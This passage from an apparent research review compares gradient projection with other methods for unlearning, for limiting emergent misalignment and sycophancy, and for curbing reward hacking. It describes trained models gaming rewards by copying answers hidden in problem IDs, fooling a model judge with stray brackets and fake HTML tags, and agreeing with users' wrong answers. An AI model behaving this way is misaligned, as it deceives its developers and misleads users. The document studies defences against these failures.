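| Llama-2-7B, 5% | −13.5 / 0.555 | −12.4 / 0.564 | −11.9 / 0.526 | −8.2 / 0.567 |
| Llama-2-7B, 10% | −13.9 / 0.393 | −11.8 / 0.541 | −12.6 / 0.475 | −2.9 / 0.500 |
| Phi-1.5, 5% | −6.6 / 0.406 | −5.8 / 0.414 | −12.4 / 0.400 | −9.5 / 0.451 |
| Phi-1.5, 10% | −50.3 / 0.300 | −13.5 / 0.410 | −19.8 / 0.403 | −7.7 / 0.412 |

GradDiff with projection beat NPO without projection on both scores in three of the four settings. In the fourth, Llama-2-7B with 5% to forget, it had higher utility but slightly worse forget quality. In the two 10% settings, NPO beat plain GradDiff on both scores, but adding projection to GradDiff improved both scores more than switching to NPO did. Comparing NPO only with plain GradDiff would not have shown this.

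When both objectives used projection (GRU), NPO's forget quality was 4 to 9 points better than GradDiff's in three settings. Its utility was about the same in two of them and 0.04 lower in the third. On Llama-2-7B with 10% to forget, projection alone improved forget quality by 2.1 points and NPO alone by 1.3, but the two together improved it by 11, so how much each contributes depends on whether the other is used.

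These figures have no reported spread across training seeds, and they are sensitive to settings. For gradient ascent with GRU, raising $\tau$ from 1 to 2 moved forget quality from −8.6 to −4.8 while utility barely changed, so differences of four points deserve some suspicion. But clipping long updates doesn't explain GRU's effect by itself, because gradient ascent with clipping and no projection still had a utility of 0.

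Another problem is that the four cells sit at different points on their trade-off curves. Wang and colleagues addressed this on Phi-1.5 by blending the weights from before and after unlearning until every model kept the same share of its original utility. At 90% of the original utility, with 5% of authors to forget, forget quality was −28.1 for gradient ascent, −20.1 for NPO, −15.2 for gradient ascent with GRU and −12.9 for NPO with GRU. With 10% to forget, the respective figures were −36.8, −35.3, −28.8 and −18.2. Adding projection to gradient ascent again improved forget quality more than switching to NPO did, although here only the runs with GRU had retain data.

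Zhou and colleagues' results are less favourable to the simple objective. They tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had to forget 5% of the authors, and measured its extraction strength, which is how much of a text the model can still reproduce.

| Method | Retained text (higher is better) | Forgotten text (lower is better) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.227 | 0.033 | 0.503 |
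| GradDiff + GU | 0.312 | 0.033 | 0.582 |
| SimNPO | 0.607 | 0.247 | 0.634 |
| SimNPO + GU | 0.798 | 0.109 | 0.667 |

Even with projection, GradDiff did far worse than SimNPO on retained text, but it had also forgotten much more. A model never trained on the authors scores 0.066 on the forgotten text, so GradDiff forgot too much and SimNPO too little. The table doesn't rule out that a milder GradDiff run might have retained much more.

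GU's gains on SimNPO are probably real. In the one setting that Zhou and colleagues repeated with several seeds, GU's scores varied by about 0.01, far less than the drop in extraction of forgotten text. Across all 72 combinations of model size, forget share and objective, GU made no score worse in 29 and had mixed effects in 43.

None of this guarantees a usable model. On MUSE, a benchmark for forgetting books and news articles, Wang and colleagues found that adding GRU to NPO with a retain loss raised the retained-knowledge score from 23.6 to 30.7, still far below the original model's 69.4. All five objectives they tried, with and without GRU, also destroyed far more knowledge than they needed to, scoring 0 on questions about the forgotten texts, where a model retrained without them scores 30.1.

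### Hazardous knowledge favours the newer objectives

On WMDP, the choice of objective mattered much more than projection. Wang and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, which starts at 58.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. GradDiff reduced that to 25.9%, about chance, and adding GRU, the projection method, raised it to 30%. NPO with a retain loss reduced it to 47.2%, and adding GRU raised it to 50.3%. Projection therefore added three or four points, while using NPO instead of GradDiff added about twenty. All four runs brought biosecurity accuracy close to the 25% expected by chance. But NPO left cybersecurity accuracy at 35%, ten points higher than GradDiff, so some of its advantage came from forgetting less.

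RMU's results as a baseline can depend heavily on who runs it. In *GRU*, Wang and colleagues reported that Zephyr-7B scored 41% on MMLU after RMU and 44% after RMU with projection. Cai and colleagues ran RMU on the same model and got 56.6%. Accuracy was 26% on biosecurity and 31% on cybersecurity in Wang and colleagues' RMU run, and 31% and 27.6% in Cai and colleagues'. Wang and colleagues had lowered $\alpha$ from its default of 1,200 to 100 because they found training unstable. This weight controls how strongly RMU preserves the model's behavior on ordinary text, so lowering it probably explains much of the lost general knowledge. A new method that scored 50% on MMLU would be 9 points above Wang and colleagues' RMU baseline but 6.6 points below Cai and colleagues'.

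Projection can also raise the retained score by weakening the unlearning. When Zhou and colleagues added GU to WGA, a reweighted form of gradient ascent, MMLU rose from 25.5% to 55%, but cybersecurity accuracy also rose, from 24.6% to 38.2%. The model scored 44.5% before unlearning, so adding GU reversed most of the forgetting. Their WMDP comparison omits RMU, which did better on both measures than WGA with GU in Cai and colleagues' run.

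### Where newer methods beat plain projection

Cai and colleagues also compared several projection methods on image classifiers. Their method, ROSU, builds on unlearning-aware minimization (UAM). At each step, UAM temporarily moves the weights to a nearby point where the forget loss is higher, computes the retain gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. If the forget and retain gradients point in similar directions, the temporary move also raises the retain loss, and part of the step goes into undoing that increase. ROSU allows only temporary moves orthogonal to the retain gradient, then adds a forgetting step in the same orthogonal direction.

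The next table shows the gap in accuracy between each method and a retrained model, in percentage points, summed over retained, forgotten and test images. The classifier had to forget either a whole class or a random tenth of its training images. The figures are averages over ten classes or three seeds.

| Task | Gradient ascent | PCGrad | OrthoGrad | GU | UAM | ROSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
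| CIFAR-10, one class | 25.0 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 18.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 100.3 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 6.5 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-100, one class | 95.5 | 5.5 | 10.5 | 22.3 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-100, random | 164.3 | 11.8 | 8.9 | 25.9 | 2.5 | 0.7 |

PCGrad, the simplest projection method here, beat GU every time and OrthoGrad twice. This may not be a fair test of GU, which Zhou and colleagues designed for language models, but more complex geometry clearly doesn't always improve results.

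UAM, which uses no projection, beat PCGrad in all four tasks, and ROSU beat UAM. This is the clearest win for newer methods over simple projection in unlearning. It is harder to tell how much of ROSU's lead over UAM comes from orthogonality, because ROSU also adds the separate forgetting step. When Cai and colleagues removed that step, the classifiers forgot too little. With that step alone, the classifiers lost too much accuracy on the retained images.

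Unlearning methods can be compared by membership attack as well as by accuracy. The attack predicts whether an image was in the training data. In the random CIFAR-10 task, it classified 11.6% of the forgotten images as unseen when run on the retrained model, compared with 8.9% after PCGrad and 7.9% after ROSU, so PCGrad was slightly closer to the retrained model.

Shamsian and colleagues found that the best unlearning method can depend on the task. They had classifiers forget images from ImageNet and averaged two relative errors, one for test accuracy and one for accuracy on the forgotten images, so lower scores are better. They compared OrthoGrad with SSD, which shrinks the weights most closely tied to the forget set. For 5,000 random images and a ResNet-18 network, OrthoGrad scored 0.016 and SSD scored 0.065. For whole classes, OrthoGrad scored 0.021 and SSD scored 0.004.

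*UNO* (Mandal and Gottwald, 2025) replaces projection with a penalty. It trains an image generator on the retain data alone and adds a penalty proportional to $\cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the retain and forget gradients. The paper compares this with a version of gradient surgery that removes the part of the retain gradient lying along the forget gradient, then descends along what remains. Each *UNO* step took about 2.5 to 10 times as long as a surgery step because lowering the penalty requires second derivatives.

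Over ten runs each, UNO took 0.055 seconds to stop a small generator from producing the digit 1, and surgery took about one second. On CelebA, UNO removed male faces in half a second, while about 4% remained after more than ten seconds of surgery. On ImageNet, where the task was to replace golden retrievers with Labradors, UNO took 6.4 seconds and surgery took 7.6, but times varied between runs by more than that difference. Image quality was similar throughout. But all methods used the same learning rate on a given dataset, and surgery might have been faster at a higher one.

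### The same methods under a shared benchmark

Part of the disagreement between papers comes from tuning. In the 2023 NeurIPS unlearning contest, Triantafillou and colleagues tuned the older algorithms generously, and the best entries still beat them. That is stronger evidence of progress than beating baselines at their default settings.

For language models, OpenUnlearning provides shared code, models and metrics for many methods. Cai and colleagues followed its procedure on TOFU with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The overall score is a harmonic mean of three parts, so one very low part makes the whole score low. The privacy part measures how closely the results of a membership attack on the model match those of the same attack on a model never trained on the forgotten authors.

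| Method | Memorisation removed | Utility | Privacy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| PCGrad | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| SimNPO | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| UAM | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| RMU | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| ROSU | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Model trained only on retain data | 0.35 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

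Plain projection lost badly here, and the last row shows why. A model never trained on the authors scores only 0.35 for removed memorisation, since it can guess some of the answers, whereas PCGrad scored 0.98. PCGrad had made the true answers far less likely than they would be for that untrained model, and an attacker can detect the difference.

The selection rule may have made this worse. Following OpenUnlearning, Cai and colleagues chose each method's settings by memorisation and utility but not privacy, which favours methods that overshoot. The rule also hurt ROSU, whose chosen setting had a privacy score of 0.74, while a smaller temporary move would have given 1.00. The TOFU scores come without seeds, so the 0.04 gap between RMU and ROSU may not mean much.

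Zhou and colleagues used the same suite and 1-billion-parameter model as Cai and colleagues but reported very different privacy scores for NPO and GradDiff. NPO scored between 0.80 and 0.95, depending on how many authors the model had to forget, compared with 0.01 in Cai and colleagues' table. GradDiff scored between 0.56 and 0.66, compared with 0.00. The two papers roughly agree on SimNPO. Their formulas may differ in detail, but in both papers the untouched model scores about 0 and a model that never saw the authors scores 1. More likely, the two teams ran NPO and GradDiff at different strengths. Shared code doesn't settle which method is better if teams can still make different choices about how strongly to apply each one.

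### Did the knowledge go, or only the answers?

All the scores so far measure a model's behavior right after unlearning. A model can stop giving an answer while its weights still encode it, and a little further training may bring the answer back. Two methods with the same scores could therefore differ completely in how well their unlearning survives further training.

Reading the model's answers doesn't resolve the matter. Zhou and colleagues present several examples as evidence that GU erases facts instead of rewording them. In one, the forgotten fact is that the invented author Hina Ameen's first book was "Manual of Mineralogy". The model with GU names a guide to geology and "the Earth's Minerals". The title has changed, but the answer still gives away her subject. (The model before unlearning also got the title wrong.)

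Mandal and Gottwald ran two more direct tests on their image generators. One was a membership attack that treats images with a low loss as likely training data. It did no better than chance on most of the models after unlearning, but this isn't evidence that unlearning worked, because the attack did hardly any better on the original models. On CelebA, the original model's score was 0.497 for retained images and 0.502 for forgotten ones, where guessing gives 0.5.

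The relearning test is more informative. It trains each model on 20 forgotten images for 50 steps, measures how often the forgotten class reappears, and divides that rate by the rate for a model that had seen only the retain data before the same training. A score of 1 means the model relearns the class as fast as one that never knew it, and a score above 1 suggests that the model still had some knowledge of the class.

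| Method | MNIST, digit 1 | CelebA, male faces |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | – |
| Gradient surgery | 0.29 | 1.33 |
| UNO | 0.27 | 1.36 |
| UNO alternating with surgery | 0.29 | 1.53 |
| Earlier feature-unlearning method | 0.26 | 1.44 |

On CelebA, every method left a model that relearned male faces faster than the retrained model did, so the methods had probably hidden the faces more than removed them. UNO suppressed the faces at least twenty times faster than surgery but was no better at removing them. Each figure comes from a single run with 128 generated images, which is too little data to rank the methods, but all four differ from the retrained model in the same direction.

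Mandal and Gottwald read the low MNIST scores as thorough removal, but the scores may instead reflect training that pushed the model hard away from the digit, which can also make it slow to relearn. A model that had never seen the digit 1 would score 1, not 0.3. Gradient ascent has the best score of all, and it had damaged the generator so badly that its digits were unrecognisable.

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues report a relearning test for their language models. The TOFU comparisons of NPO, GradDiff and the projections added to them therefore rank only how well each method suppresses answers while keeping the rest of the model usable. A developer worried about someone fine-tuning a released model on a few pages of hazardous text also needs the relearning test, with a retrained model for comparison where one exists.

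## Reward hacking and misalignment that spreads from narrow training

In unlearning, a developer can usually list what the model should keep and put it in a retain set. A developer who fine-tunes a model on a narrow task, or trains it with a reward that it can hack, wants to keep a much broader range of good behaviour, covering all the topics the training never mentions. A few hundred examples can't cover that range, so a method has to protect behaviour beyond the examples it uses. In the most direct comparison so far, gradient projection came first in one experiment and behind two competing methods in the other.

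### Seven methods, two experiments

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) tested seven methods for teaching a model a task without also teaching it bad behavior elsewhere. Each method could use a set of alignment data less than a quarter the size of the training data.

- Mixed fine-tuning adds the alignment data to the training data, sometimes with extra weight.
- A KL penalty discourages the model from changing its predictions on the alignment data.
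- A representation constraint discourages changes in the model's internal representations of the alignment data, at every hidden layer.
- Gradient projection removes the part of each task gradient that lies along the gradient on the alignment data, then passes the rest to the optimizer.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers and makes the aligned answer more likely relative to the misaligned one.
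- Safe LoRA takes a finished adapter and projects it onto the directions in which earlier chat training moved the weights.
- O-LoRA trains one adapter on the alignment data and another on the task, and penalises overlap between the two.

The first experiment used emergent misalignment. Azarbal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model, on harmful medical advice. They wanted it to give bad medical advice but behave well on every other subject. This was a stand-in for behaviour that is useful in one context and dangerous in others. The alignment data was about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.

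Mixing in this data slightly lowered alignment on general questions. Giving it more weight raised alignment but made the model worse at the task. The KL penalty and DPO had the best trade-off curves. Safe LoRA did worst of the plotted methods, and O-LoRA did so badly that Azarbal and colleagues left it off the plot. The KL penalty's advantage over mixing is fairly solid, because results varied little between runs and a separate group had already found the same advantage on the same medical data. DPO's result is harder to compare because DPO also gets examples of misaligned answers to avoid.

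The second experiment was about sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong. Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples the user proposed an answer, always a correct one, and asked for confirmation, so the assistant always agreed. The model got better at maths, including remainder problems, which were not in the training data. It also started to confirm wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly when asked directly. The sycophancy spread to other maths and, less strongly, to capital cities and medical advice. The alignment data consisted of replies correcting users' mistakes about capital cities.

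Here gradient projection had the best combination of maths ability and low sycophancy. The KL penalty and the representation constraint also looked promising, while Safe LoRA did so badly that Azarbal and colleagues again left it off the plot. Projection's first place is tentative, because the 95% confidence intervals were wide even with six training seeds per method, and just as wide for the model trained with no protection at all. Projection also had only one point on the plot, while some of its rivals had whole curves, because Azarbal and colleagues saw no obvious setting to vary. Varying the learning rate would have given projection a curve too.

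A KL penalty works much better than training on the same examples, which one commenter on the post found odd because the two should be nearly equivalent if the original model wrote the answers. A likely reason is that the KL penalty starts at zero and grows only if the model's behaviour changes. Ordinary training pulls the model towards the wording of 300 particular answers from the first step, even if it already behaves well. The model can learn those answers and still misbehave elsewhere, which Azarbal and colleagues describe as overfitting. Projection, like the KL penalty, limits changes without teaching the model any particular answer.

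The topic of the alignment data also matters. In the sycophancy experiment, only alignment data about common divisors prevented sycophancy on common-divisor questions. In a toy experiment with a similar result, Azarbal and colleagues taught Gemma to assign colours to points depending on a trigger word, then reversed the colours only for words like "happy" and "joyful". Accuracy on every other category of word fell to zero. Adding one trigger word from another category usually repaired the answers for that word but not for the rest of its category. No projection can be expected to protect behaviour whose gradients are nothing like those of the protected data.

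### When mixing in safety data works

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about mixing. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four narrow datasets of harmful answers and compared several defences. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers after training on bad medical advice. As in Azarbal and colleagues' experiment, lower is better for general questions and higher is better for medical ones.

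| Defence | General questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 51.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 35.8 |
| Persona vector | 0.2 | 29.7 |
| Random benign data, 5% | 4.4 | 52.0 |
| Selected benign data, 5% | 1.5 | 52.4 |

The last row uses examples that deliberately misaligned models predicted much less accurately than the aligned model did. Selecting these examples gave the best results overall, though each score comes from a single run.

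Azarbal and colleagues applied the KL penalty to alignment data, which left the model free to change on medical questions. Kaczér and colleagues instead applied it to the harmful training data itself, so it directly opposed learning the task. Their penalty also stopped the model from learning a harmless task in which arithmetic symbols had swapped meanings. Accuracy stayed at 0 or 1%, compared with 30 to 38% after ordinary fine-tuning.

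The variety of the data mixed in probably matters more than the amount. Mixing worked better for Kaczér and colleagues than for Azarbal and colleagues, though both used about the same number of examples (five per cent of Kaczér and colleagues' 5,400 training examples is 270). Kaczér and colleagues drew theirs from a broad dataset of ordinary requests, and Azarbal and colleagues also got better results from mixing when they switched to a more diverse safety dataset.

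The persona vector method is the closest in this study to projection. The vector is the average difference between the model's activations when a prompt tells it to be evil and when a prompt tells it to be helpful. Kaczér and colleagues *add* this vector to the activations during training, so that training pushes the weights less in that direction. This almost eliminated general misalignment, but it failed badly in reinforcement learning. On school maths problems, ordinary GRPO raised accuracy from 66% to 91%, while GRPO with the persona vector at the same strength as in the table lowered it to 38%. Kaczér and colleagues didn't test gradient projection, so we can't tell from their results whether it would have matched the selected data.

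### Why Safe LoRA and O-LoRA did poorly

Safe LoRA had looked much better in its original tests. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, start from two published versions of a model, the base version and the chat version that has had safety training. In each layer they subtract one from the other to get an alignment matrix $V = W_{\text{chat}} - W_{\text{base}}$. After a user has fine-tuned the chat model with an adapter, they project the adapter's update $\Delta W$ onto the directions in $V$:

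$$\Delta W' = V (V^\top V)^{-1} V^\top \, \Delta W.$$

They make this replacement only in layers where the directions of the original and projected updates differ enough. The method needs no data and no further training. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and applied the projection, its answers averaged 1.18 on a harmfulness scale from 1 (safest) to 5. A faster approximation, which replaces the matrix in front of $\Delta W$ with $VV^\top/\|V\|$, did slightly better, at 1.06.

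The approximation isn't really a projection, which is easiest to see with a singular value decomposition (SVD). An SVD splits a matrix into pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a size called the singular value, $\sigma$. The approximation multiplies the part of the update along each of $V$'s output directions by $\sigma^2/\|V\|$, which is never more than $\sigma$ because $\|V\|$ is at least as large as any $\sigma$. If chat training changed a layer only slightly, every $\sigma$ may be well below 1, and then the approximation shrinks the whole update. Some of Safe LoRA's original success may therefore have come from partly undoing the fine-tuning.

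Azarbal and colleagues suggest why projecting onto the difference between a chat model and its base model failed on sycophancy. That difference may be a good guide to refusing harmful requests, but chat training presumably makes models more sycophantic, so the projection could preserve the habit they wanted to prevent.

*You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) finds that the weight changes needed to make an unsafe adapter safe differ across domains, so a fixed direction calculated once, as in Safe LoRA, can't repair every adapter. The paper compares pairs of adapters trained on the same domain with and without safety data, and treats the difference between them as the correction. If all domains shared one safety subspace, these corrections should point in similar directions, but their cosine similarity across domains was only 0.028, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. By comparison,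 an adapter and its own safety-trained counterpart had a similarity of 0.207. The effects of safety training on activations were shared across domains, however, so activation projection may have a more stable target than weight projection.

O-LoRA comes from research on continual learning, where a model should learn a series of tasks without forgetting earlier ones. *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* (2023) freezes the adapters for old tasks and trains each new adapter in directions orthogonal to them. In the notation of *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning* (2025), the penalty for two tasks is $\|B_1^\top B_2\|^2$, where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the adapters' output matrices. It is zero when the adapters write to orthogonal directions.

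Azarbal and colleagues suspect that O-LoRA failed because preserving alignment is different from preserving performance on a narrow task, though they don't explain the failure in detail. There may also be a simpler reason. Qwen3-8B was already aligned before it had any adapters, so an adapter trained on a few hundred more aligned answers contains only small adjustments. Staying orthogonal to that adapter protects very little of what made the model safe.

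### Can a projection separate safety from everything else?

Safe LoRA assumes that safety occupies its own directions in the weights. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* with four experiments on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used SVD to find the largest directions in the weight change from alignment training and treated these as the candidate safety subspace. They repeated the tests with a version of each model trained only on safety data.

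In the first experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned models on either maths problems or harmful answers and kept only the part of the update inside the candidate subspace. The subspace captured the same share of both updates, although one specific to safety should have captured more of the harmful update. That share was also no larger than for a random subspace of the same size. Yet the part it captured affected behaviour more than a random part did, making maths-trained models better at maths and harm-trained models more harmful. They conclude that these directions matter for learning in general.

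In the second experiment, which was closer to what a developer would do, the model was trained on maths data mixed with harmful examples, and the candidate subspace was then removed from the update. Harmfulness fell, but so did maths ability. Compared with removing random directions, removing the candidate ones reduced maths ability more but did not improve safety more.

In one table, Ponkshe and colleagues keep only the candidate directions from the mixed update. For Qwen2.5-7B, keeping the top quarter gave a harmfulness score of 1.56, compared with 1.40 for a random subspace of the same size, while maths accuracy was 75% in both cases. This hints that the candidate directions carry somewhat more of the harm in this model, but the difference is small and the table doesn't show how much the scores vary between runs.

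The third experiment measured how much the largest directions of different updates overlap. The strongest overlap was between the harmful update and the maths update. In the models trained only on safety data, it was between the maths update and the safety update. A safety subspace should have produced strong overlap between the alignment and harmful updates, because they affect safety in opposite ways.

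In the fourth experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the models' activations on three datasets, one of maths problems and two of harmful prompts, using 5,000 prompts from each. Activations on the two harmful datasets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with activations on the maths problems.

This last experiment is weaker evidence than the title suggests, because two groups of activations can overlap completely and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose the harmful prompts all have activations near $(3, 0)$ and the harmless ones near $(-3, 0)$. The main direction of both groups is the horizontal axis, so their overlap is 1, the maximum. But a linear classifier that checks the sign of the first number separates them perfectly. By the theorem in *LEACE*, whether such a classifier can work depends on whether the groups have different averages, which the overlap score doesn't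 measure. The experiment rules out a large region of activation space that only harmful prompts use, but a single useful direction could still exist.

Other studies disagree about whether safety is confined to a small part of a model. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) found that the gradients from different refusal examples point in nearly the same few directions, so training on one general refusal could restore much of a model's safety. This is compatible with Ponkshe and colleagues' results, because useful learning may need the same small subspace. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) tested whether different datasets lead to the same safety region in the weights, and concluded that safety probably doesn't have a separable subspace. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a safety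 subspace can be recovered from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many more specific parts, but not from the original activations.

These results are evidence mainly against projections onto a fixed subspace. The gradient projection that did well on sycophancy doesn't assume a fixed subspace, because it recalculates the protected gradient during training. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses a similar approach. Like PCGrad, it projects the task gradient only when it conflicts with the alignment gradient. It then adds some of the alignment gradient, so the model also continues to train on safety.

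### Confining reward training to trusted directions

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, use projection to keep only a few directions that they trust, rather than to remove a dangerous one.

Their test environment comes from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025). The model gets maths problems and earns reward for the right final answer, but the prompt contains that answer, disguised as a problem ID. Copying the ID earns full reward on every problem. This takes even less skill than overwriting the tests in Wong's coding environment. The model's written reasoning can still look normal, so reading it often doesn't reveal the cheating. The true reward is the model's score with the loophole removed.

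Trusted-direction projection has four steps:

1. Train the model for a small number of supervised steps on clean data, and record the change $\Delta W$ in each weight matrix.
2. Decompose $\Delta W$ by SVD and keep the output directions $u_1, \dots, u_K$ with the $K$ largest singular values. The number $K$ is the rank.
3. Give each direction a weight equal to its share of those singular values, $\alpha_i = \sigma_i / (\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_K)$.
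4. During reinforcement learning, replace each weight gradient $G$ with

$$G' = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \alpha_i\, u_i u_i^\top G.$$

Under the plain update rule, this lets a layer's output change only along the $K$ trusted directions. It doesn't restrict which inputs cause the change, so the model could still learn to respond to the problem ID if the response uses those directions. At rank 1, $\alpha_1 = 1$ and the formula is an ordinary projection. At higher ranks it also shrinks the gradient. For example, singular values of 3 and 1 give weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

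Deng and colleagues chose this method after comparing a clean training run with one that learned to hack. In the clean run, the main direction of the weight change at step 20 had an average similarity of about 0.8 to the direction at step 80. In the hacking run, the average was about 0.2 lower, and in some layers the similarity fell below 0.1. This fits their theory that hacking begins when training leaves its original path. But a model that switches from solving problems to copying answers would change direction anyway, so the comparison doesn't show whether the change in direction causes the hacking or results from it.

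The experiment compared four ways of training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 24,379 problems: projection, plain reinforcement learning, gradient regularization and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). Gradient regularization penalises large gradients, and SAM favours weights that still perform well after small changes. The table shows the true reward.

| Method | Peak | After one epoch | After two epochs |
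|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.390 | 0.000 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.440 | 0.000 |
| Projection, rank 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, rank 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, rank 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

After two epochs (passes through the training problems), no model trained without projection could still solve any problems without the loophole, while the models trained with projection still solved about half.

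### The same table at each method's peak

The gap nearly disappears if each method stops at its best point, though Deng and colleagues don't present their numbers this way. At their peaks, plain training scored 0.505, SAM 0.525 and projection between 0.522 and 0.541. The best projection run beat SAM by 0.016, and the rank-1 run was slightly behind SAM. With the 1,498 problems held out for validation and evaluation, a score near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.013, so a gap of 0.016 could easily be noise. Taking the best of three ranks also favours projection.

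In this experiment, projection therefore helps mainly by keeping the model from collapsing, and much less by making it better at maths. Preventing collapse can still be valuable, because a developer who doesn't know the true reward can't tell when it peaks and stop training there. But projection requires clean data, and a developer with clean problems could use some of them to measure the true reward and stop in time.

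The table doesn't include Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's score before training. If the model could already solve about half the problems, projection may have prevented hacking partly by keeping the model from learning much.

The two-epoch column also appears to end just before the rank-5 and rank-10 runs began hacking. If the stated batch size of 2,048 counts answers, each update covered 256 problems with eight answers each, and two epochs took about 190 updates. Deng and colleagues report that the rank-5 and rank-10 runs stayed free of hacking until step 200, so a third epoch might have looked quite different for them. The rank-1 run still had not reached the hacking level of proxy reward after 400 steps.

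Only projection received clean supervised data. To find out whether the projection itself slowed the hacking, Deng and colleagues would need to give the other methods the same data, for instance by training on it briefly before plain reinforcement learning. They would also need to try a random subspace of the same rank, because a layer may have thousands of output directions, and restricting its updates to any five of them might slow hacking. Ponkshe and colleagues ran random-subspace controls, but Deng and colleagues report none. They also report no repeated runs with different seeds, though they call the work preliminary and presented it at a workshop.

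Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, offer a better model for this kind of comparison. Their method, SignCert-PO, gives less weight to an answer if a small change in the reward model would reverse whether training encourages or discourages it. On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, it won 60% of comparisons with human-written summaries, against 21% for a standard variant of GRPO, averaged over three seeds. They also compared SignCert-PO's *final* true reward with the standard method's *peak*, as if the standard run had been stopped at the ideal moment. SignCert-PO was still ahead, so its advantage there doesn't come only from avoiding a late collapse.

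### Why gradient regularization did well elsewhere

Gradient regularization scored zero after two epochs in Deng and colleagues' table, but it did very well in the paper that proposed it for this purpose. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, train the model to maximise

$$J(\theta) - \gamma\, |\nabla J(\theta)|^2,$$

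where $J$ is the average proxy reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the effect of the penalty, they take a small step along the gradient, calculate the gradient again and compare the two. The extra calculation adds little time, since generating the answers takes far longer than updating the weights.

The penalty steers training away from sharp peaks, where a small change to the model causes a large change in reward. Ackermann and colleagues argue that such peaks are often errors in the proxy reward. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar answers, and two nearly identical answers get very different proxy rewards, then at least one of those proxy rewards must be wrong.

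The table shows some of their results with Qwen2.5 models. The first three rows give accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and the last shows how often the model's answers beat reference answers on AlpacaFarm, a test of instruction following.

| Task and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, rule-based reward, 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
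| GSM8K, reward from a model judge, 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, reward from a model judge, 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

The results for the 0.5B model average three seeds, with standard deviations of up to 3.8 points, so the 17-point lead over the KL penalty with a model judge is unlikely to be due to chance. Without a penalty, the model learned to fool the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags.

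The type of loophole probably explains much of the difference between the two papers. A string of odd brackets may fool a judge only if it has exactly the right form, so the peak in reward is sharp. Copying the answer from a problem ID works on every problem, and a slightly different model could still do it, so that peak is probably broad and flat. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method might favour peaks that are flat but wrong, though they say they know of no proxy reward that has them. Deng and colleagues' environment may be an example, but they don't report how sharp its peaks are.

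The penalty can also vanish once hacking is complete. If all eight answers to a problem copy the ID and earn full reward, every advantage is zero and the reward produces no gradient. The penalty on the squared gradient is then at its minimum and does not discourage copying. Gradient regularization did help before that point. After one epoch, it reached a true reward of 0.39, compared with 0.19 for plain training.

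The settings also differed. Ackermann and colleagues tuned the strength of gradient regularization on AlpacaFarm and used the win rate during training to stop those runs early. Deng and colleagues don't report what strength they used, and their learning rate was twice as high. Ackermann and colleagues point out that SAM is equivalent to gradient regularization with particular settings, so it adds little independent evidence. The table of trusted-direction results therefore compares projection with plain training and two closely related methods.

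That table doesn't include a strong KL penalty. Deng and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.001 in all their runs, while Ackermann and colleagues used 0.05 on GSM8K. Ono and colleagues found that even SignCert-PO collapsed at 0.001 on their summarisation task, although it worked well at 0.01. These coefficients aren't directly comparable across tasks with different reward scales. But a KL penalty has only one number to tune and needs no clean data, so it is the obvious baseline to try next against trusted-direction projection.

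## Testing whether the claimed mechanism does the work

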